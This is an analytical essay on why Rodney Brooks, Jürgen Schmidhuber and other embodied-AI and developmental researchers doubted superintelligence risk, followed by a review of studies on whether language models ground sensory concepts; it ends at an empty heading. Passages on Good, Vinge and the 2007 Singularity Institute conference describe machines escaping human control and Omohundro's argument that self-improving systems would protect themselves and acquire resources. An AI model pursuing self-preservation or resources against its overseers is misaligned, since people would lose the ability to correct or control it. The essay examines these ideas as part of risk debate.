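# Why embodied and developmental AI researchers dismissed superintelligence risk, and which of their reasons survived

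## Who were the doubters, and what did they doubt?

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The fear that such a machine might escape human control is almost as old as the electronic computer, and organizations and conferences devoted to it appeared around 2000. Many AI researchers did not share this fear. Some of the most prominent worked in behavior-based robotics, developmental robotics and artificial curiosity, neighboring fields in which they had spent their careers trying to build machines that learn and act for themselves. Rodney Brooks directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, published some of the first designs for a curious machine in the early 1990s.

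Researchers in all three fields think a machine gets knowledge by acting and finding out what happens, and that engineers cannot simply type it in. The fields differ a good deal on what follows from that.

### Three research programs

The standard mobile robot of the 1970s sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and carried it out, always in that order. The best-known example was Shakey, from the Stanford Research Institute, which could find its way from room to room and push blocks about. It succeeded in easy conditions. Brooks pointed out in *New Approaches to Robotics* that Shakey operated in specially prepared rooms, where the obstacles were large painted blocks and wedges.

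Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided the work differently, into eight levels of competence. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, and level 1 is wandering about without hitting anything. The higher levels progress from exploring and map-making to planning changes in the world and reasoning about how objects behave. The engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it and never alters it. The next layer runs on top and takes over by suppressing signals in the layer below. If the upper layer is too slow to produce anything, the lower one carries on.

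Brooks's robot stood about 30 inches tall and carried a ring of twelve sonar sensors. At level 0, its software treated every object the sonar detected as a source of repulsion that weakened with the square of the distance, added the repulsions together, and drove the robot away whenever the total grew large. A separate module stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. The software used no stored floor plan. With level 0 alone, the robot sat in open space until somebody came near, and two people could herd it through a doorway. Level 1 chose a new heading about every ten seconds and adjusted it to avoid obstacles. With both levels running, the robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours.

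Brooks's 1986 robot had working code for the bottom two levels and a partial version of the next. The levels that involve reasoning about objects were planned but not yet built. The robot was therefore good evidence that a machine can get around a real room without a central model of it, but no evidence either way on whether thinking can grow out of layers like these. In *Peer Review*, a blog post, Brooks recalls that both reviewers advised against publishing the paper, but the editor published it anyway. He says the design led directly to the Roomba, which has sold more than 30 million units.

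Behavior-based robotics is the practice of building robots from simple layers that link sensing directly to action, with little or no central model of the world. Two of its terms recur throughout the debate. *Embodiment* means having a body that acts on the world and immediately senses the effects. *Situatedness* means responding to one's current surroundings rather than to an abstract description of them.

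Developmental robotics takes childhood as its model, so the robot acquires skills in stages, through experience. In its most ambitious branch, autonomous mental development, the programmer does not know what tasks the robot will have to learn. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001) contrasts this with ordinary practice, in which an engineer starts from a task, designs a representation to suit it and writes a program around that representation. If the program learns, it only adjusts numbers within the engineer's representation. A developmental engineer instead designs a body and a general learning program, switches the robot on, and leaves people to raise it.

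Their example was a robot called SAIL. After a person had pushed SAIL "for a walk" along the corridors of a large building, it could steer itself through similar corridors using its two cameras. A human minder let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button. These are modest skills, and the case for expecting more of the method rested partly on experiments with ferrets. Neuroscientists had rerouted the nerves from the ferrets' eyes into the pathway that normally serves hearing, and the ferrets learned to perform visual tasks with their auditory cortex. Weng and colleagues thought this suggested that one set of developmental principles serves several senses, and that a single program might therefore do the same for a robot.

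They also held that a robot cannot learn complex skills without first learning the simpler ones they depend on, just as nobody learns to write before learning to hold a pen. They had in mind robots for undersea exploration and nuclear waste cleanup, not superintelligence. But if the same is true of every kind of mind, and if the stages of learning cannot be rushed, then no machine will go from an infant's abilities to a genius's in a weekend.

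A robot without a set task needs a way to choose what to do. Artificial curiosity provides one by rewarding a learning system for improving its own predictions, and not only for reaching outside goals. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) lists Schmidhuber's 1991 work among the first implementations of the idea. For the experiment, the researchers put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and one to bash. The robot could turn its head, bash, and crouch to bite, but nobody had told it that biting achieves something only when an object is in front of it.

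The obvious rule for such a robot would be to seek out whatever it predicts worst. That rule breaks down in front of a television showing static, because nothing is harder to predict, and the robot would stare at the screen for hours. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore rewarded the *fall* in error. After each action the software takes the difference between the predicted and the actual sensor readings, squares it, and averages the result over recent attempts of the same kind. The reward is then:

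learning progress = average error some time ago − average error now

In an invented example, the error for biting drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Progress is 0.10, so the robot keeps biting. The error for static stays at 0.50, so watching it brings no reward. The two average errors being compared have to come from similar situations, or the robot could collect reward by repeatedly looking at the static and shutting its eyes. On the mat, the AIBO first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then moved on to harder things, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing. No one had programmed that order. Schmidhuber's own later measure, compression progress, is the improvement in how many bits the learner saves when describing its past observations.

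### The argument they were answering

Alan Turing had already warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject). Later writers took up the version by the statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the debate its central term.

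Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the resulting rapid rise in machine intelligence an intelligence explosion. He argued that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

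Those steps alone do not imply that improvement would be "rapid". If each round of redesign brings half the gain of the round before, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. There is no such ceiling if each round brings a slightly larger gain than the last. Good's argument shows that each improvement could lead to further improvement, but not how large the later gains would be.

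Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him tend to leave out that condition, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the famous passage without it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, included it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but thought Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which gave later doubters good reason to be wary of predicted dates.

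The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Good's condition into a research program. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report from its San Francisco conference, describes the institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. The institute thought that machines, even if they didn't hate us, would not be friendly unless somebody designed them to be, and that designing them that way is hard. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine which values the ancient Greeks would have given their machines. Those machines would have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery. He also pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking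 every 31 seconds. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued at the same meeting that self-improving systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

The developmental idea had followers in that hall too. Sam Adams of IBM, whose Joshua Blue project aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old, held that a machine would have to follow the same path humans did, and Ben Goertzel planned to raise virtual babies in online worlds. Bailey came away thinking that many of the would-be builders favored rearing an AI like a child, but was not reassured, because these babies, unlike real ones, could raise their own intelligence without limit. Believing that a machine needs a childhood is therefore not enough to make someone a doubter. A doubter must also believe that the childhood would be slow, and that it would stay slow after the first machine had been through it.

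### Five premises

Spelled out, the worry rests on these claims:

1. Engineers can build a superintelligence without giving it a humanlike body or a humanlike childhood.
2. They could do so within decades.
3. The machine could then improve itself quickly.
4. Its aims might conflict with ours.
5. It could act on those aims in the world.

Each reason for doubt goes after a different part of the list, and most of them leave the rest alone.

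| Reason for doubt | Premise it denies | What it can still grant |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence needs a body and direct dealings with the world | 1, and through it 2 | A conflict of aims, some centuries from now |
| A mind has to grow up in stages | 1 and 3 | Machines that surpass us in the end |
| Progress comes in small steps | 3 | Superintelligence within decades |
| Superior machines would be curious about us | 4 | Rapid self-improvement, and soon |
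| Superior machines would be indifferent to us | 4 | Rapid self-improvement, and soon |
| A machine without hands can do little harm | 5 | Hostile aims |

Brooks and Schmidhuber had different reasons for doubt, and they contradict each other on how fast AI will advance. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a 2014 essay on Robohub, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Schmidhuber expected rapid self-improvement within decades, but took comfort in the idea that superior machines would find us interesting. If he is right about the timing, Brooks's reassurance fails. Schmidhuber's own reassurance may still be true if Brooks is right, but nobody will need it for a very long time. Citing them as two experts who agree that there is nothing to fear leaves out their most important disagreement.

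The objection that intelligence needs a body is also weaker than it looks, because engineers can build bodies, as Brooks has done throughout his career. Needing a body would make the machine harder to build and delay its arrival, so the objection amounts to denying that it will come within decades. It is no reason to think the machine would be slow or kind once built.

Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, has made the general argument that a doomsday scenario depends on a long series of ifs and fails if any one of them does. The arithmetic is sound, but someone who gives each of the five premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should still give all five together about 17 percent, which is an alarming probability of losing human control. Harm could also come about in other ways. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, notes that somebody might deliberately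 build a malevolent machine, whose aims would conflict with ours from the start.

Every premise also relies on the word "intelligence", which is ambiguous. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, called it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. A machine might surpass everyone at mathematics but be unable to clear a table. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on which abilities "intelligence" is taken to include, and a roboticist includes different ones from a mathematician.

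### What "dismissal" covers

People dismissed the danger for different reasons. Some held that it was impossible. Others thought it possible but too distant to work on. Still others accepted that superior machines are coming, perhaps soon, but denied that they would be hostile.

The existing surveys classify the doubters differently. Yampolskiy sorts more than thirty objections under six headings and borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's distinction between denying that the problem is real and admitting it but arguing that we should not try to solve it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate people who deny the danger from people who doubt its extent. Neither division has an obvious place for Schmidhuber, who could accept nearly everything the Singularity Institute said about what machines will be able to do. Both surveys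 come from people who think the risk is real, and Yampolskiy even compares the doubters to climate change deniers. The comparison is too harsh, since he himself grants that the evidence about future systems is weaker and that nobody can test a machine that does not yet exist.

Yampolskiy observes that most doubters give superintelligence a very small chance, though usually not zero. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel was judging likelihood, so new evidence could change its view.

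Brooks is among those who think the danger is too distant to worry about. He told the writer Martin Ford that nobody had anything nearly as good as an insect, so he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon. Even if superintelligence is far off, it doesn't follow that safety work can wait. The machine might be a century away and the means of controlling it even further off, in which case it would be sensible to start early. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy press this point. They also quote the best answer to it, from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared specific safety proposals to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. The two sides disagree about whether useful safety work can begin before anyone knows what the machine will look like, and its arrival date bears only indirectly on that question.

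Schmidhuber's belief that superior machines would have no quarrel with us concerns what they will want, not when they will arrive, so no advance in AI, however sudden, counts against it. It also leaves less room for error than Brooks's forecast. If Brooks is wrong, people may see the machines improving and have some time to change course, but they may learn that Schmidhuber guessed wrong about motives only from a machine that already surpasses them.

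## Why did Brooks think a dangerous machine would need a body?

Brooks thought a machine could threaten people only if it understood them, and that understanding starts with having a body. In his view, a program that had never bumped into anything or picked anything up would be manipulating symbols that only its programmers understood. He developed this argument around 1990 to criticize mainstream AI research, not to answer fears of superintelligence.

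### The world as its own best model

That research rested on the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. On this view, perception supplies the symbols, and the reasoning part of a program can ignore what they stand for. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) objected that no single description of a scene would serve every purpose. In a classic puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program receives a list of boxes, bananas and what is above what. The list is useless if the monkey wants to know whether the bananas are rotten. Whoever wrote it had already solved a good part of the problem by deciding what mattered.

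Brooks proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. A robot built this way has little use for a stored description of its surroundings because "the world is its own best model". That model is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so the robot only has to sense the world in the right way and often enough.

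Herbert, one of the MIT robots, wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. A laser system steered Herbert until its arm lined up with a can, but didn't signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm's software monitored the wheels, and when they stopped turning, the arm began to feel around. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. So if a person handed Herbert a can, it would grip the can and pull back its arm just as if it had found the can itself.

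Brooks thought such robots could be more complex than this. Another one, Toto, built a map out of small active processes, one for each landmark it found, and used the map to reach a chosen place. So a grounded robot could have something like an inner picture of the world, provided it built that picture from its own sonar and compass readings.

Brooks used the history of life to argue that this route leads all the way to human intelligence. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Most of that time passed before there were vertebrates, and nearly all of the rest before there were humans. Brooks inferred that the hard part was the ability to move around, sense the surroundings and stay alive, and that language,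 expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once that ability exists.

Brooks also considered the alternative explanation that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case AI researchers could skip the first three billion years and start with symbols. He replied that robots run by symbolic reasoning performed worse than physically grounded ones. But that comparison covers only the things robots do. It suggests that symbols are a poor way to steer a machine around an office, but it provides little evidence about programs that don't have to steer anything.

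The time evolution took is a doubtful measure of difficulty. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, pointed out that evolution cannot plan ahead. It keeps a new part only if the part is useful right away, so it had to produce very complicated animals for other reasons before it reached general intelligence. Human designers can aim at general intelligence from the start and change several parts at once. Even if Brooks's inference is correct, it is not very comforting, because most of the work would be done once a machine matched a mammal's everyday abilities, and reason might follow quickly.

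### Situated, embodied, or both

Brooks defined situatedness and embodiment separately in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), since a machine can have either one without the other. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), a yearly review of his own forecasts, repeats the definitions word for word and gives an example of each combination.

| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
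| Not situated | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot thrown into the air that senses only its own motion and moves its limbs to stop spinning, until a net catches it |
| Situated | A robot face that talks with a person and matches its words, tone and expression to theirs | A warehouse cart that avoids people, goes where the warehouse's computer sends it, and lets anyone who grabs the handle push it with a light touch |

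The talking face is the most useful case for this debate. It has cameras and moving parts, but Brooks does not count it as really embodied because it does not physically interact with its surroundings. A program that answered messages as they arrived would presumably be situated too, even though it has no body.

In 1991 Brooks gave two reasons for insisting on a body. One was that researchers with a real robot have to run it and see whether their ideas work, so they can no longer argue in conference papers that a simulated camera is realistic enough. He found that working with real robots made many seemingly important problems disappear, and turned others that nobody had worried about, mostly in perception and action, into major hurdles.

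His other reason was that a program can't get meaning from words alone. It might define "cup" as a kind of vessel and "vessel" as a kind of container, and continue through an entire encyclopedia without reaching anything but more words. Brooks's slogan was "The world grounds regress," meaning that the chain of definitions has to end in physical contact with things.

Only the argument about meaning bears on whether a bodiless machine could think, since a researcher can value honest tests and still believe that a program on a server might pass them. Brooks was less certain about meaning than the slogan suggests. He wrote that without ongoing participation in the world, an agent has only random symbols. But he also asked "can there be disembodied mind?" and answered that the biological evidence suggests the human mind is too closely tied to the world for this to be safe to assume. He said that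 whether his approach would succeed was an empirical question.

Alan Turing had considered the question in the 1940s and chosen to start without a body. As Brooks recounts in a later blog post, Turing thought building a robot was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, though he did not say it was the only way, and he considered it too slow and impractical. He suggested finding out what a brain could do more or less without a body, starting with games and language learning, but he feared that languages might depend too much on sense organs and the ability to move around.

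### The 2014 essay

By November 2014, well-known people in technology who did not work in AI were warning the public about malevolent machines. Brooks answered them with the old argument in an essay for Robohub. He wrote that a malevolent AI would need the intent to do harm, dexterous hands or other tools, "a direct understanding of the world", and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. Most of the essay is about understanding, and some of its best evidence comes from his own companies' products.

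Brooks thought the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world, since most others repeated a single task or relied on a human operator to make their decisions. The Roomba comes out on schedule and copes with rearranged furniture. When it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. But it treats a person as just another obstacle, whereas dogs and even sheep recognize humans as a special kind of thing. It has no concept of houses, or of people having anything to do with the dirt. Baxter, a robot from his later company Rethink Robotics, learns tasks from a human trainer and backs off when it bumps into somebody, but its software does not connect the person it bumps into with the person who trains it.

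A neural network of the time could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but Brooks said it did not know what a cat was or that cats are much more like dogs than like salamanders. It also could not explain how it knew something, or work out what would follow if that knowledge were false.

Combining the two kinds of machine would be an obvious remedy, but Brooks said nobody was really trying to connect a Roomba or a Baxter to something like IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The difficulties, he said, were enormous and poorly understood, and the benefits were unknown. The missing piece was grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Researchers had known about this "symbol grounding problem" for decades but had made little progress on it. Brooks added that there had been little demand for a solution. That weakens his case,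 because neglect is poor evidence that a problem is hard, and demand can change within a few years.

Brooks's main example of knowledge without grounding was Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to write down common sense. Lenat's team wrote millions of logical sentences about the world, hoping to capture what people learn in childhood. In 1991 Brooks called the approach "totally disembodied" and predicted continued regress until the system had some form of body. In 2014 he reported that Cyc still had not led to an AI with even a simple understanding of the world. Pushpinder Singh at MIT had also set up a website, Open Mind Common Sense, where ordinary people could contribute common-sense facts. Both collections helped researchers, but nobody had done anything dramatic with them.

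His prediction held up, but Cyc's lack of a body may not be why it failed. Cyc also did very little learning, since people entered its knowledge by hand, and either defect might have been enough. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the early attempts to build intelligence without senses. He accepted that they had failed, but noted that "we tried it and it didn't work" applies equally to intelligence that does not walk on two legs. Anyone who blames the missing senses has to explain what senses contribute to thinking.

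Brooks also warned against relying on faster computers to advance AI. Winged aircraft had been flying for more than a century, but researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT had only recently got one to land on a branch like a bird. Faster computers helped, but they did it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks was similarly skeptical about copying the brain. Biologists already had a complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons when he wrote his 1991 paper, and they still did not understand how the circuits controlled its behavior. In 2014 he wanted to see a simulated worm do everything a real one does before he would believe in a simulated human cortex.

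The comparison with birds also weakens Brooks's argument, because airplanes became dangerous without being able to do everything birds can. They crossed oceans and bombed cities long before one could perch on a branch, as nearly every bird can.

### From animals to every possible mind

Set out in order, Brooks's argument is roughly this:

1. A machine that meant to harm people would have to outwit them.
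2. To outwit them, it would have to understand them and the world they live in.
3. Understanding requires grounding.
4. Only a body that acts in the physical world can provide grounding.
5. Nobody knows how to give a machine with a body anything like human understanding, and finding out will most likely take centuries.

The fourth step is the weak one. If a program can get its grounding without a body, slow progress in robotics is no guide to when a dangerous machine might arrive. The main support for this step is that animals, including humans, became intelligent through their bodies. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that even if every intelligent agent so far has been an embodied organism, it does not follow that every possible one must be. Those agents are also all made of living cells, and Brooks, who builds robots, does not think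 intelligence requires cells.

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding, but argue that any external environment can provide it if the environment has consistent rules and responds to what the agent does. They imagine a language program on the internet that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might try selling code fixes and data processing, then do more of whichever brings in more. A human helper transfers money and passes identity checks, but contributes no ideas. The program never touches anything, but it can tell whether its plans work by whether customers pay.

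The conclusion of this thought experiment depends on how Ma and Narayanan define intelligence. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. Their definition doesn't require a feel for physical objects. But they concede that the first intelligent machines will probably have bodies, because a rich and consistent artificial environment is hard to build. So even if Brooks is wrong that intelligence requires a body, he could be right that embodied machines are the likeliest route to it.

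The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean at least three things, and Brooks's writings contain support for each. The strongest version is that nothing can have concepts without a body that is still dealing with the world, which would make a bodiless superintelligence impossible. Brooks suggests this in his remark about random symbols. But people who become completely paralyzed still know what a cup is, so a mind can evidently keep its concepts after its body has stopped acting.

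A defender could answer that the paralyzed person used to handle cups. This reply makes a weaker claim, that a mind needs a body to acquire its concepts. The argument from evolution supports at most this weaker claim, which offers much less protection because people can copy software. Only one robot would have to learn what cups and people are, and its owners could then load the result onto any number of computers without bodies.

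The most modest version of the claim is that a body is necessary only for physical skill, and this is where Brooks is most convincing. He complains in the 2026 scorecard that the methods companies use to train robots to walk and handle objects ignore the robots' forces and inertia, or try to cancel them out. The result, he says, is "just apps with legs and arms". A robot that looks after an old person has to give support when the person leans on it, and it has to control the swing of a closing door. Brooks may well be right, but a machine could be bad at all of this and still outwit people in writing. His 2014 conclusion therefore depends at least on the claim about acquiring concepts. It also requires that nothing else, such as a record of other people's experience, can replace the machine's own experience.

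### Performance and competence

In 2015 Brooks made a separate argument that does not depend on bodies. When a person does one thing well, we can reasonably assume they have a range of related abilities. He thought people were making the same assumption about machines, where it fails, and inferring general competence from a good performance.

Brooks's first example was chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2015 dozens of laptop programs had higher ratings than any human had ever achieved. Yet such a program could output no explanation for preferring a move except that it left the opponent with worse options. A strong human player can teach someone else what makes certain kinds of moves good. The program could only serve as a sparring partner, and it did not know that it was playing a game.

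His other example was a network that correctly labeled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can label the photograph also knows how a baby is put together. Brooks thought the network might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and it could not have told a robot where to hold the bottle. He compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives were imminent. In 2017, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, he still complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly.

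Brooks was right to warn against careless inference, since a machine's success at one task is weak evidence that it can do another. But a computer beat Kasparov without understanding that it was playing chess. To show that people are safe, Brooks would have to show that a machine cannot plan, persuade or write software well enough to do damage unless it has the broad competence of a person who does those things. In the 2015 essay he assumes this without arguing for it. His examples also describe the programs of the time, and he was careful about what might come next. He noted that researchers were already working on the network's poor grasp of space, and that many experts had once wrongly dismissed backpropagation, the learning method behind it.

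### A sense for code

Brooks's 1991 papers soon drew a direct reply, *Intelligence without Robots*. It argues that even researchers who want complete agents in real environments do not have to build robots. They can use operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less and demand less specialized skill. An operating system counts as a real environment because files appear and disappear, other users interfere, and wrong commands have consequences.

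Others objected to the time robots take up. In an October 2000 mailing-list message headed *Re: AI: Rodney A. Brooks online papers*, one critic complained that robotics researchers spent their time building, lubricating and repairing robots instead of testing ideas about thinking. The critic thought AI was still so primitive that simulated environments were challenging enough. *Post-Embodied AI*, on Ben Goertzel's website, describes a compromise in which the AI controls a simulated body. Simulated worlds offer less to sense and do than the physical one, but they are much easier to experiment with.

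In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky agreed with Brooks that leaving out the senses had been a mistake, but he asked why an artificial mind should have human ones. He wanted to design new senses for worlds inside the computer, such as one for billiard balls, one for a 100-by-100 Go board, and one for computer code. Most of the complexity of human vision goes into working out which objects produced the light reaching the eye. An AI in a simulated world could skip that step and receive accurate information about its surroundings directly. Yudkowsky gave up the physical body but kept what Brooks called situatedness, since he still wanted these worlds to be uncertain and unpredictable, and to require action in real time.

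The sense for code was the boldest of the three. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, insisted that he meant the comparison with the brain's visual cortex to be exact. The eye and brain detect simple features such as edges and build them up into objects without conscious thought. A codic cortex would likewise notice small features of a program, then larger ones. His later paper considers two programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program calls itself to get the earlier numbers, while the other builds up the sequence by adding in a loop. A human reader has to work out that these different-looking programs do the same job, but an AI with a sense for code would see it at a glance.

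Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time. He thought an AI with a sense for code might beat humans at programming before it matched them at much else. Such a sense would be more dangerous than a sense for billiards, because a program that is good at writing programs might be able to improve itself.

The Foresight Institute's blog post *Singularity and the codic cortex* disputes this. It argues that computers are good at the bookkeeping side of programming, but the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about. A special organ for code would not help much with that, the post argues, and probably could not be far better at programming than the whole mind is at everything else. This objection partly restores Brooks's demand, since writing good software for a hospital requires knowing how hospitals work. It is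 weaker when the program is about another program, which an AI can run and observe. In 2002 neither side had much to show. Brooks's robots worked, but he had deliberately built them without a reasoning system, and Yudkowsky's sense for code was still a proposal.

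## Did language models show that intelligence does not need a body?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It has no body, and the earliest ones learned only from text. In September 2025, Brooks conceded in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that these models had become better at language and at answering general questions than anyone had expected, with "none of the long expected grounding" in the real world. He wrote that this made most researchers' heads spin, including his own.

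Brooks did not concede that the models understand anything. In his 2026 scorecard, he describes a language model as producing something that sounds like an answer. He once asked ChatGPT which library functions he needed to adapt a compiler to a new Apple chip. The names it gave fitted Apple's style perfectly, but the functions did not exist.

Language models showed that fluent language does not require a body. Concepts, reasoning and skill with physical objects might still require one, and the evidence differs for each.

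### Color, space and smell

Brooks suggested that a mind without a body has only random symbols. If so, a network that had learned about colors only from text should be unable to tell that red looks more like orange than like green.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this with three of OpenAI's GPT models in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They described pairs of colors, sounds or tastes in text, had the models rate how similar each pair was, and compared the ratings with data from people who had actually seen, heard or tasted them. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none. The best model in each category reached 0.92 for musical pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for color, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The consonant result is better than it looks, because the correlation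 between two halves of the human group was only 0.46. The models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

One of the three, GPT-4, was trained on pictures as well as text, but pictures probably don't explain its result for color. It beat the average of the two older models by 0.15 on color and by 0.16 on pitch and taste, where pictures wouldn't help. Arithmetic may explain more of the color result, because the researchers identified each color by its hex code, six characters that give the amounts of red, green and blue light. A model could achieve part of that result just by comparing numbers.

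*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) instead used people's own descriptions of colors, such as "dark green", in up to ten languages. Inside a model, each layer turns the description into a long list of numbers, and the researchers checked whether colors that look alike to people get similar lists. In six small open models, one of which had trained on images, the match was poor, between 0 and about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was best in the early and middle layers and weakened toward the output. Yet a simple classifier using the lists from the best layers identified colors with 96.7 percent accuracy.

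Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about color and not how people see it. The two results may be easier to reconcile than this conclusion suggests. One of the descriptions in their data is "shark skin", and the numbers for that phrase represent sharks and skin as well as a color. The information about color could therefore be accurate but make up only a small part of what those numbers represent.

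Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) got a clearer result with place names in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names through Meta's Llama-2 model and found that a simple formula turned the model's internal numbers into each place's approximate latitude and longitude. But knowing where cities are doesn't help in judging whether a sofa will fit through a door. *The Missing Root* (2026) argues that language models have no mechanism for that kind of judgment, because they process everything as a chain of separate symbols and lack any inner sense of shape, orientation or clearance.

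In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) adapted a classic test of mental imagery. One item tells the reader to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left and attach a capital J to the bottom, which gives an umbrella. Many psychologists had thought such puzzles impossible to solve without picturing them. McCarty and Morales wrote 48 new items, so that no model could have read the answers, and scored every response out of 5. A hundred people averaged 2.85, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. GPT-5's average fell to 2.04 when the researchers cut its written reasoning to a minimum. Having another model draw each step did not help. The models seem to have solved by description what people solve by picturing. People also answered "I don't know" 54 times, which the models never did.

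The experiment can't show that text alone is enough, because the companies behind the winning models disclose little about their training, which may have included images. Open models did badly. McCarty and Morales compared versions with and without image training in only one model family, and found no significant difference.

The largest test of what text leaves out is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). It used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words under matching instructions. Seven scales cover general qualities, such as how pleasant or how big a thing is. Six cover the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. Five cover movements of the hands,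 torso and other parts of the body.

The researchers then counted how often a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another:

| Kind of scale | Model matched people | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 16 | 28 |
| Senses | 4 | 24 |
| Movement | 2 | 20 |

The decline is steep, but all six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. On touch, vision and hand movements, it agreed with individual people better than people agreed with one another. Most of its improvement over GPT-3.5, which had trained on text alone, came on scales connected with vision, so training on pictures probably helped. It was not enough, though, because Gemini had also trained on pictures and matched people on none of the eleven scales for the senses and movement.

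A newer study complicates the finding. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the weakness in GPT-4o-mini, whose overall pattern of ratings for the senses and movement correlated with the human pattern at only 0.19. Further training on people's ratings of other words raised the correlation to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The model improved without a body, through training on what people report about their own senses and movement. But it may have learned little more than how to fill in this kind of questionnaire, because training it on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format hardly improved its ratings.

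*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models rated 751 nouns on scales such as taste, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. But when the models freely listed what comes to mind for abstract words such as "justice", the best scored 0.37, compared with about 0.97 for people. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people do, and larger models were no better. Models can evidently produce much of the sensory and emotional information when asked for it, but they do not draw on it the way people do.

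Both kinds of test measure how closely the models resemble people. Someone born without a sense of smell might also rate flowers oddly, but that would not make them worse at chess or at committing fraud. So the results don't settle whether the models have concepts in the full human sense, but they do rule out the possibility that the models' words are random symbols.

### Reasoning from the other end

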